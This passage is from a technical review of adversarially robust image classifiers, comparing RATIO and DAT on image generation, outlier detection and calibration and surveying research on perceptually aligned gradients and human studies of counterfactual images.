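The main results table of the same paper gives adversarial training alone a distance of 28.41 instead of 33.04. The robust accuracy is identical and the ordinary accuracy differs by 0.09 points. Both distances were already in the 2025 version. Yin and colleagues do not explain the gap, which might come from a different checkpoint or a different number of search steps. The gap doesn't change the order of the methods, but RATIO's outlier term lowers the distance by about a third from 33.04 and by less than a quarter from 28.41.

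The third row is the fairest comparison with RATIO, which also distorts its training pictures strongly, for example by blanking out a square. DAT is ahead by 6.6 points there, and milder distortions add another 6.3. Yin and colleagues conclude that a loss designed for generation improves pictures more than one designed for detecting outliers. This is probably right, but DAT's search can also travel four or five times as far from the outlier as RATIO's attack. Testing RATIO with a larger search distance, or DAT with a smaller one, would show how much of the gap is due to distance.

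The comparison also depends on how Yin and colleagues chose checkpoints and the number of gradient steps. They kept the DAT checkpoint with the best Fréchet distance but chose adversarially trained networks by robust accuracy. This favours DAT, though hardly by enough to explain a gap of this size. For every method, they searched for the number of steps that gave the best distance. With steps of length 0.2, this was 22 for adversarial training alone, 31 for RATIO and 33 for DAT. Further steps make the images worse. On CIFAR-10, training on outliers therefore seems to let the gradient keep improving images for more steps.

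When generation starts from outliers, traces of the original background remain in the pictures, as Yin and colleagues acknowledge in their conference slides. Starting from pure noise avoids this but gives a worse distance, averaging 11.98 over three runs against 7.57 for the best DAT network. A person might well prefer some of the pictures without the leftover background.

On CIFAR-100, RATIO's distance was 24.17, no better than the 23.59 for adversarial training alone. The difference is too small to interpret, since DAT's distance had a standard deviation of 0.25 between runs on this dataset. DAT reached a distance of 10.73, but its accuracy was 65.8%, against 72.2% for adversarial training alone. A version with a longer search during training improved the distance to 9.53 but lowered the accuracy to 60.1%.

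Augustin and colleagues reported in 2020 that attacking outliers during training makes a classifier more robust on inliers. Their method, RATIO, raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 70.4% to 73.3% with an inlier budget of 0.5, and from 65.0% to 70.5% with a budget of 0.25. In the 2026 comparison, which used a different network and a budget of 0.5, the gain was half a point on CIFAR-10 and zero on CIFAR-100. Augustin and colleagues attributed part of their gain to RATIO training on more pictures, which reduces overfitting. Outliers would therefore add less to a training recipe that already limits overfitting.

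### Counterfactuals at matched confidence

Yin and colleagues also compare the methods' counterfactuals at similar confidence in the target class, apparently on CIFAR-10. RATIO reached an average confidence of 0.89 with a class-wise distance of 43.18 at a budget of 8. DAT reached about the same confidence with a distance of 25.53 at a budget of 4.

Budgets of 4 and 8 are large, allowing average changes of about 18 and 37 brightness levels in every colour value. Augustin and colleagues had stopped at 3. Yin and colleagues start from training pictures, which the classifiers have learned to label correctly, so the search has to change them more than the misclassified pictures in the 2020 panels. In one of Yin and colleagues' examples of a misclassified picture, DAT needed a much smaller budget. The classifier took a deer for a bird, and its confidence in "deer" rose from 0.09 to 0.70 at a budget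 of 1.0 and to 0.99 at 3.0.

Matching confidences without temperature rescaling is less exact than it looks, because RATIO is underconfident on inliers. If RATIO gives the target class 0.89 and one rival class the remaining 0.11, the temperature of 0.43 that Augustin and colleagues found for their CIFAR-10 network raises 0.89 to 0.99. With a single rival class, a raw confidence of only 0.71 would become 0.89. After rescaling, the RATIO pictures that match DAT's confidence are therefore from some budget below 8. It is hard to say whether they would have a better class-wise distance, which penalises both artefacts and remnants of the original class. A smaller change introduces fewer artefacts but leaves more of the original class in the picture.

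A gap of almost 18 points is unlikely to disappear entirely, so DAT's counterfactuals probably look more like the target class. But the comparison includes only an ordinary classifier, RATIO and DAT, with no curve for adversarial training alone, so it cannot show whether RATIO's outlier term improved its counterfactuals.

### ImageNet and the effect of the norm

Yin and colleagues did not train RATIO on ImageNet, so the results there compare DAT only with adversarial training. The table gives the maximum number of search steps that DAT used during training.

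| Network | Training | Accuracy | Robust accuracy (l2) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial training | 64.9% | 40.0% | 15.12 |
| ResNet-50 | DAT, 15 steps | 61.3% | 40.0% | 6.87 |
| ResNet-50 | DAT, 30 steps | 56.0% | 37.1% | 5.28 |
| WideResNet-50-4 | Adversarial training | 71.3% | 45.9% | 37.33 |
| WideResNet-50-4 | DAT, 30 steps | 64.5% | 45.8% | 6.23 |
| WideResNet-50-4 | DAT, 65 steps | 58.8% | 40.7% | 4.94 |
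| ConvNeXt-L | Adversarial training | 78.3% | 33.4% | 44.46 |
| ConvNeXt-L | DAT, 110 steps | 75.8% | 56.4% | 3.29 |

Yin and colleagues found that the best number of gradient steps for the adversarially trained ConvNeXt was zero, so its distance of 44.46 is that of the unchanged outlier photographs from which generation starts. The adversarially trained WideResNet, at 37.33, improved on this baseline by only seven points, although it was more accurate and more robust than the ResNet-50, which reached 15.12.

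With DAT, the distances of all three networks fell below 7. The best, 3.29, is about level with the 3.30 of VAR-d16, a dedicated image generator, though the strongest generator in the comparison reached 1.73. ConvNeXt's apparent jump in robust accuracy comes mostly from a change in the attacks used for training rather than from learning to generate. The starting network had trained against l-infinity attacks, which limit the change to each colour value separately, and DAT trained it against l2 attacks instead. Its robust accuracy under l-infinity attacks fell from 59.4% to 51.9%.

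Yin and colleagues also trained a ConvNeXt with l-infinity attacks throughout. Its images looked grainy, with scattered bright pixels, while the l2 version's were smooth. They attribute the difference to how each norm limits changes. The l-infinity norm limits each value separately, so nothing discourages the search from changing every pixel, whereas under l2 each change reduces how much the other values can change.

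The grain barely affected the Fréchet distance, which was 4.11 for the grainy pictures and 3.29 for the smooth ones. The two DAT versions of ResNet-50 differed by more than that. The Inception Score was even slightly higher for the grainy pictures, at 320.7 against 310.2. A gap of about one point in Fréchet distance between two classifiers is therefore weak evidence of which one's pictures a person would find cleaner.

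### Confidence on attacked outliers

RATIO's original purpose was to keep a classifier's confidence low on attacked outliers. The test of this measures how well confidence, meaning the highest class probability, separates inliers from outliers. It reports the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen inlier gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen outlier. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing, and below 50% the outliers tend to get the higher confidence.

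Augustin and colleagues computed this in 2020 for six kinds of outlier, none of them used in training. They then attacked up to 1,024 outliers of each kind, using 100 steps and five random restarts to raise the confidence as far as possible within an l2 budget of 1.0. A stronger attack might find worse cases, so the figures for attacked outliers are upper bounds. The averages for CIFAR-10 were:

| Training (inlier budget) | AUC, unchanged outliers | AUC, attacked outliers |
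|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.2% | 1.6% |
| Outlier exposure | 96.5% | 8.7% |
| ACET | 94.7% | 81.9% |
| Adversarial training (0.5) | 88.9% | 57.4% |
| Adversarial training (0.25) | 92.7% | 42.0% |
| RATIO (0.5) | 95.6% | 83.6% |
| RATIO (0.25) | 95.0% | 84.3% |

Outlier exposure recognises unchanged outliers best, but it fails almost completely when the outliers are adversarially attacked. Adversarial training on inliers gives some protection against these attacks, but it is worse than ordinary training at recognising unchanged outliers. Only the two methods that attack outliers during training do well on both unchanged and attacked outliers.

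The averages make all the methods look slightly better because two of the six kinds of outlier are noise, which RATIO detects easily. Over the four sets of photographs alone, the AUC on attacked outliers is 79.2% for RATIO with the smaller inlier budget and 36.3% for adversarial training with the same budget. Adversarial training reaches 53.6% with the larger budget. The gap between RATIO and adversarial training is as wide on the photographs as in the averages over all six kinds of outlier.

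Augustin and colleagues also plotted average confidence against attack size. Around CIFAR-10 test pictures, RATIO behaved much like adversarial training with a budget of 0.5, which is consistent with the two methods producing similar counterfactuals for ordinary pictures. Around outliers, confidence rose slowly for RATIO and ACET, while every other method became overconfident.

### The 2026 rerun

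Yin and colleagues repeated the test with three kinds of outlier, the same budget of 1.0 and their own larger networks. These are the AUC values on attacked outliers:

| Inliers | Outliers | Adversarial training | RATIO | DAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 63.6% | 75.2% | 64.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 83.1% | 91.3% | 83.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Uniform noise | 79.0% | 100.0% | 82.6% |
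| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 40.9% | 38.0% | 51.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 48.6% | 43.6% | 58.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Uniform noise | 50.5% | 58.8% | 22.8% |

The CIFAR-10 rerun confirms the 2020 result. RATIO was well ahead on attacked outliers and also ahead on unchanged ones. Adversarial training did better than in 2020, perhaps because the network was newer or the attack was weaker. DAT detected photographs about as well as adversarial training alone, although DAT trains on outliers.

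On CIFAR-100, RATIO beat adversarial training in only one of six tests, the one with attacked noise. The 2026 network used in these tests may not be typical of RATIO. In 2020, RATIO separated unchanged uniform noise from CIFAR-100 images with an AUC of at least 99.6%, but the 2026 network reached only 77.7%. The 2020 networks were also strongly underconfident on CIFAR-100 before temperature rescaling, with calibration errors of 23% to 24%. The 2026 network's error was 4.5%, close to the 4.2% of adversarial training alone. Its accuracy, robust accuracy and best number of generation steps were also nearly the same as those of adversarial training. The outlier term seems to have hardly affected it. If so, the six tests and its Fréchet distance of 24.17 are weak evidence about the method.

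In the 2020 results on CIFAR-100, RATIO with the smaller budget averaged 54.5% on attacked outliers, against 29.9% for the better of the two adversarially trained networks, but most of that lead came from noise and photographs of classrooms. On attacked CIFAR-10 pictures, RATIO reached 28.9% and the adversarially trained network 27.3%, and on a set of ImageNet photographs both reached 31.3%. With a hundred classes, RATIO seems to have learned little about outliers that resemble its inliers.

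With CIFAR-100 as the inlier set, DAT did better than both other methods on attacked photographs, contrary to the general pattern. But it did worst on unchanged photographs, and it usually gave attacked noise higher confidence than real pictures. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, DAT did worse than adversarial training in all six tests.

DAT's energy can also be used as a score for detecting outliers. On CIFAR-10, the energy detected attacked noise with an AUC of 99.8%, compared with 82.6% for the confidence. But on attacked house numbers, its AUC was only 60.5%, compared with 83.3% for the confidence. A photograph of a house number is much closer to a real picture of an animal than noise is, and DAT only raises the energy of the pictures that its search generates.

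### Calibration

DAT is better calibrated than adversarial training on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 its calibration error was 18.4% and it was overconfident.

On ImageNet, calibration error rose as the generated images improved. For Yin and colleagues' ResNet-50 networks, it was 9.2% with adversarial training, 15.0% with a 15-step search and 24.6% with a 30-step search. The Fréchet distances for the same networks in *Joint Discriminative-Generative Modeling via Dual Adversarial Training* were 15.97, 6.64 and 5.88. The worst-calibrated network was a WideResNet with an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 34.7%, which implies an average confidence of about 90%.

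Temperature rescaling corrected much of RATIO's calibration error and might do the same for DAT on ImageNet, but Yin and colleagues report DAT's unrescaled errors. Without rescaling, the same confidence value is much less reliable for a DAT counterfactual on ImageNet than for one on CIFAR-10.

### Whether one classifier can have both properties

Compared with adversarial training on CIFAR-10, DAT cut the Fréchet distance of generated images by about two thirds but barely changed the detection of attacked outlier photographs. RATIO improved the images less and detection much more. Image quality and low confidence on outliers are therefore separate properties, and replacing one method's outlier term with the other's improves one property and worsens the other.

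RATIO's strong distortions do not explain why it detects outliers better than DAT. When Yin and colleagues gave DAT the same distortions, it still detected outliers less well than RATIO, though the gap was narrower on noise. They attribute the difference to the two methods' objectives and suggest combining them. The two terms are compatible in principle because they constrain different properties of the logits, but they might interfere in practice, since RATIO flattens the class differences around the same outliers where DAT's search starts.

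The earlier paper *Learning Energy-Based Models with Adversarial Training* (Yin, Li and Rohde, 2022) gives some reason for optimism, because it used attacked outliers to train a model that generated realistic pictures and also resisted attacks on outliers. But that model only separated real pictures from others. It had no classes, so it did not have to keep class confidence low. DAT's energy, which derives from that model, did not reliably detect attacked photographs.

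DAT has a separate trade-off between generation and classification. Changing the weights of the two losses shifts the balance, though less than changing the length of the search does. When Yin and colleagues favoured the generative loss on CIFAR-10, the Fréchet distance was 8.77 and the accuracy 91.2%. When they favoured classification, these were 10.02 and 92.5%. They think the trade-off arises because one network has to serve both purposes, and features suited to realistic pictures are somewhat less suited to robust classification. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Classifier Can Do More*, similarly describe a tension between accuracy, robustness and generation, which they call an "inherent trilemma". Their study addresses the same general problem but does not rerun RATIO or DAT.

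No one seems to have independently replicated the comparison between RATIO and DAT yet. The detection results on CIFAR-10 are the best supported, since two groups obtained them six years apart and the second had no stake in RATIO. The Fréchet distances and the matched-confidence results come only from the group that designed DAT.

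## Experiments on which classifiers have aligned gradients

RATIO, DAT and adversarial training differ in several ways, so comparing them cannot show which property of a classifier makes its gradients recognisable. To test the possible causes more directly, researchers have made classifiers robust without adversarial training, weakened adversarial training until it gave little protection, and trained classifiers to have aligned gradients to see whether they became robust.

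### Robustness from random noise

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested whether the effect depends on adversarial training. They used randomised smoothing, which averages a network's class probabilities over many copies of a picture with random noise added:

$$\hat f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x+\varepsilon)\big]$$

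The number $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. A small change to the picture barely shifts the cloud of noisy copies, so the average barely changes, and this makes it possible to prove robustness. If the two most probable classes have probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, no change with an l2 length below

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\Big)$$

can alter the answer, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For $\sigma = 0.5$ and probabilities of 90% and 5%, this length is 0.73.

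Their smoothed network, a ResNet-50, was trained on ImageNet photographs with added noise but no adversarial examples. They started from a photograph and followed the gradient of the target class's logit, averaged over 20 noisy copies, for 300 steps. The l2 budget was 40, which allows an average change of about 26 brightness levels per colour value. An ordinary network turned the photographs grainy. The smoothed network, like an adversarially trained one, added visible features of the target class, even when the photographs and classes were chosen at random.

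Kaur and colleagues also varied the noise, judging the resulting pictures by eye. With $\sigma = 0.25$ the search scattered features of the class across the picture, and with $\sigma = 1.0$ it tended to produce one coherent object. Stronger noise makes a smoothed classifier more robust and less accurate, so here the more robust classifiers gave better pictures. But when they switched to a base network trained by attacking the smoothed classifier, which gives much better robustness guarantees, the pictures did not look very different.

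In 2022, Boreiko and colleagues saw few class features in the counterfactuals of a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with random noise, which seems to contradict this result. However, they allowed less than half as much change per colour value and used different images and networks. Averaging over noisy copies probably doesn't explain the difference, since Kaur and colleagues found that pictures made with a single noisy copy per step were only slightly less developed.

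There is also a theoretical reason to expect training with noise to favour meaningful gradients, even though the loss has no explicit term for them. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) derives how the classification loss changes as the training noise grows, and the result contains a gradient-alignment objective.

### Small training budgets

Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, kept adversarial training but reduced the budget. They trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with l-infinity budgets from 1 to 8 brightness levels per colour value, and attacked each version with ten steps of projected gradient descent:

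| Training budget | Accuracy | Robust accuracy, 4 levels | Robust accuracy, 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 90.88% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| 1 level | 90.95% | 34.33% | 4.53% |
| 2 levels | 90.88% | 50.76% | 14.41% |
| 4 levels | 89.79% | 61.28% | 27.30% |
| 8 levels | 87.25% | 73.99% | 47.37% |

The network trained with a budget of one level almost always failed under the stronger attack, yet its gradients followed the object in the picture. When Aggarwal and colleagues attacked the networks with a budget of 32 levels, cats turned into dogs, frogs into deer and trucks into cars, while attacking the ordinary network produced only noise. High robustness is therefore not necessary for recognisable gradients.

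Judging by the table, small budgets also don't seem to reduce accuracy, but this is less certain because the ordinary network reached only 90.9%, while the one Augustin and colleagues trained in the same year reached 96.2%. A fully trained network might lose some accuracy even at a budget of one level.

In two further tests, moderate budgets were better than large ones. When networks trained on house numbers classified handwritten digits without further training, the ordinary network got 54.0% right, the networks with budgets of 1 to 4 levels got 76% to 77%, and the one with a budget of 8 levels got 69.3%. On photographs of birds, a network adversarially trained with a budget of 0.5 located the bird in 77.9% of cases when told the species, compared with 60.4% for the ordinary network and 69.9% for a network with a budget of 2. Both tests suggest that the useful features weaken when the budget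 gets too large, though neither measures gradients.

### Scoring alignment against a generator

Kaur's and Aggarwal's groups had no number for alignment. Srinivas and Bordt introduced one in 2023 by comparing a classifier's input gradient with a gradient from a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise from pictures. If $D(x,\sigma)$ is the generator's cleaned-up version of picture $x$, then

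$$\nabla_x \log p(x,\sigma) = \frac{D(x,\sigma) - x}{\sigma^2}$$

points from the picture towards more probable ones. They measured how similar the two gradients look with LPIPS, which compares the internal responses of another network to two images and agrees well with human judgements of similarity.

The experiments used ResNet-18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 in four ways: with adversarial training, random noise, a penalty on gradient length, or a penalty on how much noise changes the output. They varied the strength of each method and repeated the runs with ten random seeds. They also tested the off-manifold theory with an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct pictures. The autoencoder estimated 128 directions of plausible change around each picture, out of 3,072 possible directions. The experiments then added random noise either along these directions or perpendicular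 to them and measured how much the classifier's output changed.

As they strengthened the robust training, the classifiers passed through three regimes:

| Regime | Sensitivity off the manifold | Sensitivity along the manifold | Accuracy | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | High | High | High | Noisy |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Low | Nearly unchanged | High | Recognisable |
| Excessive robustness | Low | Low | Falls steeply | Less recognisable again |

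The pattern was the same for all the training methods, so it does not depend on how a classifier becomes robust. Pretrained ImageNet networks also became more aligned as their robustness increased. On ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, alignment declined again when the budget was too large. These results explain why ranking classifiers by robust accuracy need not give the same order as ranking them by picture quality, since a classifier can gain robustness by ignoring differences that matter to people.

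The diffusion model is an imperfect reference because its gradient reflects which images are probable, whereas an ideal classifier's gradient would reflect what separates one class from the others. In the main CIFAR-10 comparison, Srinivas and Bordt summed the logit gradients of all ten classes, so that comparison cannot show whether the gradient for "deer" adds antlers. They repeated the test with one class at a time and a class-conditional generator, and got the same pattern.

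### Training for alignment directly

All these experiments start with robustness and look for alignment. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, did the reverse. They trained only on unmodified pictures, and added a term to the ordinary classification loss that rewards each logit's gradient for pointing in a chosen direction $g(x,t)$:

$$L(e_y, \hat p_f(x)) + \lambda \sum_{t=1}^{K} \Big[1 - \cos\big(\nabla f_t(x),\, g(x,t)\big)\Big]$$

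The cosine depends only on direction, so the term does not directly reward short gradients, which researchers already knew could increase robustness. Nobody has the correct gradients for real pictures, so the experiments used four substitutes. Three of them point from the picture $x$ to a representative of class $t$: an arbitrary training picture from the class, the average of all its training pictures, or the picture most similar to $x$ in a sample of the class. The fourth uses diffusion models to compute the gradient towards probable pictures of class $t$ and subtracts the gradient towards probable pictures in general, which leaves the direction that distinguishes the class.

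They tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack, an ensemble of strong attacks:

| Training | Accuracy | Robust accuracy, l2 budget 0.5 | Robust accuracy, l-infinity budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Aligned to one picture per class | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| Aligned to the class average | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
| Aligned to the most similar picture | 80.7% | 42.1% | 7.5% |
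| Aligned to diffusion gradients | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| Adversarial training, l2 | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| Adversarial training, l-infinity | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

Every version of the alignment term made the classifiers considerably robust, although they were not trained on attacked images. Robustness increased with the term's weight, $\lambda$. With diffusion gradients, robust accuracy under l2 attacks was 0% at $\lambda = 0$, 22.5% at 0.1, 48.3% at 0.5, 50.9% at 1 and 55.4% at 2, and the altered images looked more like their target classes as $\lambda$ increased.

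The alignment term had advantages outside the standard test. At an l2 budget of 1.0, twice the budget used in adversarial training, the diffusion version had 30.4% robust accuracy, compared with 18.8% for the l2-trained classifier. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, it reached 66.0%, compared with 46.0% for l2 adversarial training, and its accuracy on unmodified images was almost 20 points higher. Diffusion gradients may have an unfair advantage here because they give the classifier information from a separate generator. However, the class-average version needs no generator and still reached 58.9%.

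Ganz and colleagues conclude that robustness leads to aligned gradients and aligned gradients lead to robustness. Their experiment shows that training for aligned gradients can make a classifier robust, but not that the alignment itself protects it. One version of the experiment uses a single picture per class as the target. If a logit's gradient pointed towards a fixed picture everywhere, the logit would depend only on the distance to that picture, so it would ignore most fine patterns. Training towards such a target therefore encourages a smoother response as well as more recognisable gradients, and the smoothness might provide the robustness.

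Aligned logit gradients do not strictly imply robustness, because adding the same function to every logit, as Srinivas and Fleuret do, changes how the gradients look but not how robust the classifier is. The loss of Ganz and colleagues discourages this because it pushes the gradient for each class in a different direction.

These experiments suggest that adversarial training is one of several causes of aligned gradients. Any training seems to produce them if it makes the classifier insensitive to patterns people don't notice while keeping it responsive to those that separate the classes. Robustness measures only the insensitivity, so robust classifiers usually have aligned gradients, but robustness does not guarantee them.

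### Features that people cannot see

A recognisable gradient is only useful as an explanation if it shows what the classifier uses. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) found that the noise in an ordinary classifier's gradient can contain information. They distinguish robust features, which survive a small attack, from non-robust features, which predict the label well but which a small attack can reverse and people cannot interpret.

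In one of their experiments, the researchers slightly change a photograph of a horse so that an ordinary classifier classifies it as a deer, and then label it "deer". They repeat this for the other training pictures, so the new training set looks mislabelled to a person. When the target classes are random, only the perturbations connect the pictures to their new labels. A network trained on this set still classifies ordinary, correctly labelled test pictures well, so the perturbations must contain patterns that also occur in real photographs of the target classes. In a companion experiment, they build a dataset that contains only robust features, and ordinary training on it produces a classifier with some robustness.

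Later work disputes how widely this holds. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that a network should be able to learn good general representations from non-robust features alone if they are as useful as natural ones, and questions whether it can. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features are small parts of visible ones, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) adds that some adversarial examples use no features and exploit blind spots in one set of network weights, which it calls "adversarial bugs".

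On any of these accounts, an ordinary classifier's gradient can look like static and still be accurate, because the classifier does respond to patterns that look like static. A robust classifier's gradient looks better partly because robust training changed which patterns the classifier uses. Recognisable antlers in its gradient are therefore evidence about the robust classifier and do not reveal which patterns an ordinary classifier used in the same photograph.

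### Planted features

Nobody knows which pixels a classifier ought to use in real photographs, so *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) introduced BlockMNIST, a dataset in which the relevant pixels are known. Each picture stacks two blocks vertically in random order. One holds a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other holds a square patch that is the same for both classes. Ordinary and adversarially trained networks both classified 99.99% of the test pictures correctly. Blanking out the patch almost never changed their predictions, so the networks were using the digit.

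The ordinary networks' gradients nevertheless highlighted both blocks, while the robust networks' gradients highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues suspected that the ordinary gradients were highlighting places where the digit appears in other pictures, an effect they call feature leakage. To test this, they made a version of the dataset in which the digit is always on top. The ordinary networks' gradients then highlighted only the digit.

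Experiments on a smaller dataset suggest how adversarial training prevents leakage. Each example has ten numbers. Nine are 0, and the other, always among the first five, is +1 or −1 and gives the class. A classifier can add up the first five numbers and answer correctly every time, but its gradient is then equally strong at all five positions. An attacker who can change each number by 0.35 can also flip its answer, by turning a sum of 1 into 1 − 5 × 0.35 = −0.75. A classifier that counts only the part of each number beyond 0.35 still has a score of 0.30 after this attack, and its gradient is zero at the four empty positions. When Shah and colleagues trained networks on such data, the ordinary ones weighted all five positions equally, and those robust to changes of 0.35 highlighted the one that gives the class. How larger networks avoid leakage is still an open question.

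They also tested real pictures. They ranked each picture's pixels by gradient size, kept only the highest-ranked or only the lowest-ranked, blanked out the rest, and trained new networks on each version. If the gradient marks useful pixels, networks trained on the highest-ranked pixels should be more accurate. When the gradients came from ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, those networks were less accurate whenever fewer than 40% of the pixels were kept. When the gradients came from robust networks, they were more accurate, and the advantage grew with the perturbation budget used in robust training.

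In 2023, Srinivas and Bordt ran a similar test in which a letter "A" appeared above or below a handwritten digit. They added noise to the letter or to the digit and compared how much the output changed. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger for a robust network.

These are the most direct tests of whether gradients show the right features, and robust classifiers pass them. But the patch and the letter carry no information about the class, so no classifier had a reason to rely on them. If the patch had appeared mostly beside the digit 0, a robust classifier might well have used it, and its gradient would then have shown a recognisable patch. The tests also measure only where the gradient is large at the unchanged image, while a counterfactual search moves much further. They don't check whether the features the search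 adds are the ones the classifier relied on for the original image.

*Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that adversarial training does not ensure that a classifier uses meaningful features, since its explanations can be stable under attack and still point at the background. The method adds a loss that compares a map of the regions influencing the decision with a mask of the regions that should matter. They report a 37% gain in accuracy under attack over competing methods, with 16% more training time. The mask supplies a person's judgement about which features are legitimate, which robustness alone does not provide.

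### The pictures a classifier accepts

Gradients at test pictures describe a classifier's behaviour only near those pictures. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the whole set of inputs to which a classifier gives more than 90% confidence for a class, such as "cat". To sample from this set, they started at random noise and followed the gradient of the class's log-probability until the confidence passed 90%. They then estimated how many dimensions the set has. One of their measures, the participation ratio, uses the variances $\lambda_j$ of the samples along their principal directions:

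$$d = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

If the samples vary equally in 100 directions and not at all in the others, $d$ is 100. If one direction accounts for nearly all the variation, $d$ is close to 1.

The dimension $d$ is about 10 for real CIFAR-10 pictures of one class, but about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for the pictures that an ordinary network confidently assigns to that class. This second set therefore extends in nearly every direction and comes close to almost any picture. Salvatore and colleagues argue that this is why a small change is enough to turn a dog into a "cat". Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the dimension fell as robust accuracy rose. The search also had to travel further from the noise to reach the lower-dimensional sets, as the explanation predicts.

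Even the most robust networks had a dimension of about 250, some 25 times that of real pictures, and most of their samples still looked like noise. A network with 71% robust accuracy produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer, whose classes had dimensions of 140, 133 and 80. A network with 43% robust accuracy produced nothing recognisable in any class. ImageNet networks followed the same trend, and an ordinary ResNet-50 had a dimension of more than 130,000, out of a possible 150,528.

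A robust classifier can turn a photograph of a horse into a convincing deer and also confidently label a great many patches of noise as deer. The search for a counterfactual starts at a photograph, so the result may look far better than a typical image that the classifier confidently labels as deer. The counterfactual is therefore a poor guide to how the classifier labels images far from photographs.

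Using the same confidence threshold for every network weakens the comparison between them. Robust networks typically assign 60% to 70% confidence to CIFAR-10 test images that they classify correctly, while ordinary networks often assign more than 95%. A 90% threshold therefore excludes many ordinary photographs of cats from a robust network's "cat" set. Salvatore and colleagues chose this threshold to study the images that a network classifies as clear examples, but repeating the measurement with a threshold adjusted to each network, or with temperature rescaling, would show whether the dimensions depend on this choice.

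They also tested CLIP, a vision-language model that learned to match pictures with captions. CLIP has no fixed list of classes, so they searched for pictures whose similarity to a caption was at least 0.6. Real photographs usually reach about 0.3 and noise about 0.25. For "a photo of a bedroom", the set of such pictures had more than 135,000 dimensions, compared with about 20 for real photographs. A caption of meaningless letters gave about the same number, and all the samples looked like noise. The threshold is so high that it excludes most photographs matching the caption, so the result describes extreme inputs rather than CLIP's normal use. Learning from captions evidently does not produce aligned gradients by itself. The encoder was an ordinary one, so the experiment did not test whether adversarial training would produce them in CLIP as it does in image classifiers.

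### The missing test of the outlier term

None of these experiments isolates the effect of RATIO's outlier term on which features a classifier uses. Kaur's, Aggarwal's, Ganz's and Shah's groups trained their classifiers without outliers, and Salvatore and colleagues did not include RATIO among the 18 networks they compared. Augustin's and Yin's groups compared RATIO with adversarial training alone, but they measured confidence, robustness and image quality, which do not identify the features behind a decision.

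Planted features would make such a test possible. Suppose two classifiers train on photographs of fish that often include an angler holding the fish, one with an outlier term and one without. If some of the outliers show anglers without fish, the uniform target penalises the first classifier for predicting "fish" on them, so it should learn to rely less on the angler and more on the fish. If the outliers contain no people, the term does not discourage relying on the angler, and the first classifier's counterfactuals for "fish" might show a person's hands as clearly as the second's. The outlier term's effect on features would then depend mainly on what the outlier set contains.

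## Studies with human observers

Researchers often call the gradients and counterfactuals of robust classifiers "interpretable", but the word covers three claims. It can mean that people see the intended class in the changed picture, that they find the picture realistic and the change no larger than necessary, or that they can use the picture to predict what the classifier will do or to correct it. The third claim matters most for an explanation. A picture can meet one of these standards and fail another. For example, a picture of a horse with crudely drawn antlers looks fake, but people may learn more about the classifier from it than from a flawless photograph of a deer.

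The 2020 RATIO paper reports no human study, and Yin and colleagues judged DAT by computed scores and their own inspection. All the robust classifiers in the experiments below were adversarially trained only on inliers. The results therefore concern the inlier training that RATIO shares with other methods and provide no direct evidence about its outlier term.

### Recognising the intended class

Observers in the 2020 panels knew the target class when they judged the pictures. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) avoided this problem in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* by not telling observers the target. They took photographs from Restricted ImageNet, the nine-class dataset also used to test RATIO, and ran targeted PGD to push each one towards each of the other eight classes. They guided the search with four ResNet-50 networks, one with ordinary training and three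 with adversarial training at l2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10.

Gaziv and colleagues recruited 119 participants online through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then chose one of nine labels, without knowing which class the search had aimed at. Some trials showed only a blue circle or triangle. The researchers used mistakes on these trials to estimate how often each participant answered at random, and corrected the results for random answers.

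Image changes computed with the network trained at a perturbation budget of 3 shifted participants' choices towards the target class the most. When these changes had a budget of 30, participants chose the target class 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Changes computed with the ordinary network did not move participants towards the target, and neither did blending in a photograph of the target class within the same budget. The effect therefore depends on the particular pixel changes computed with the robust network.

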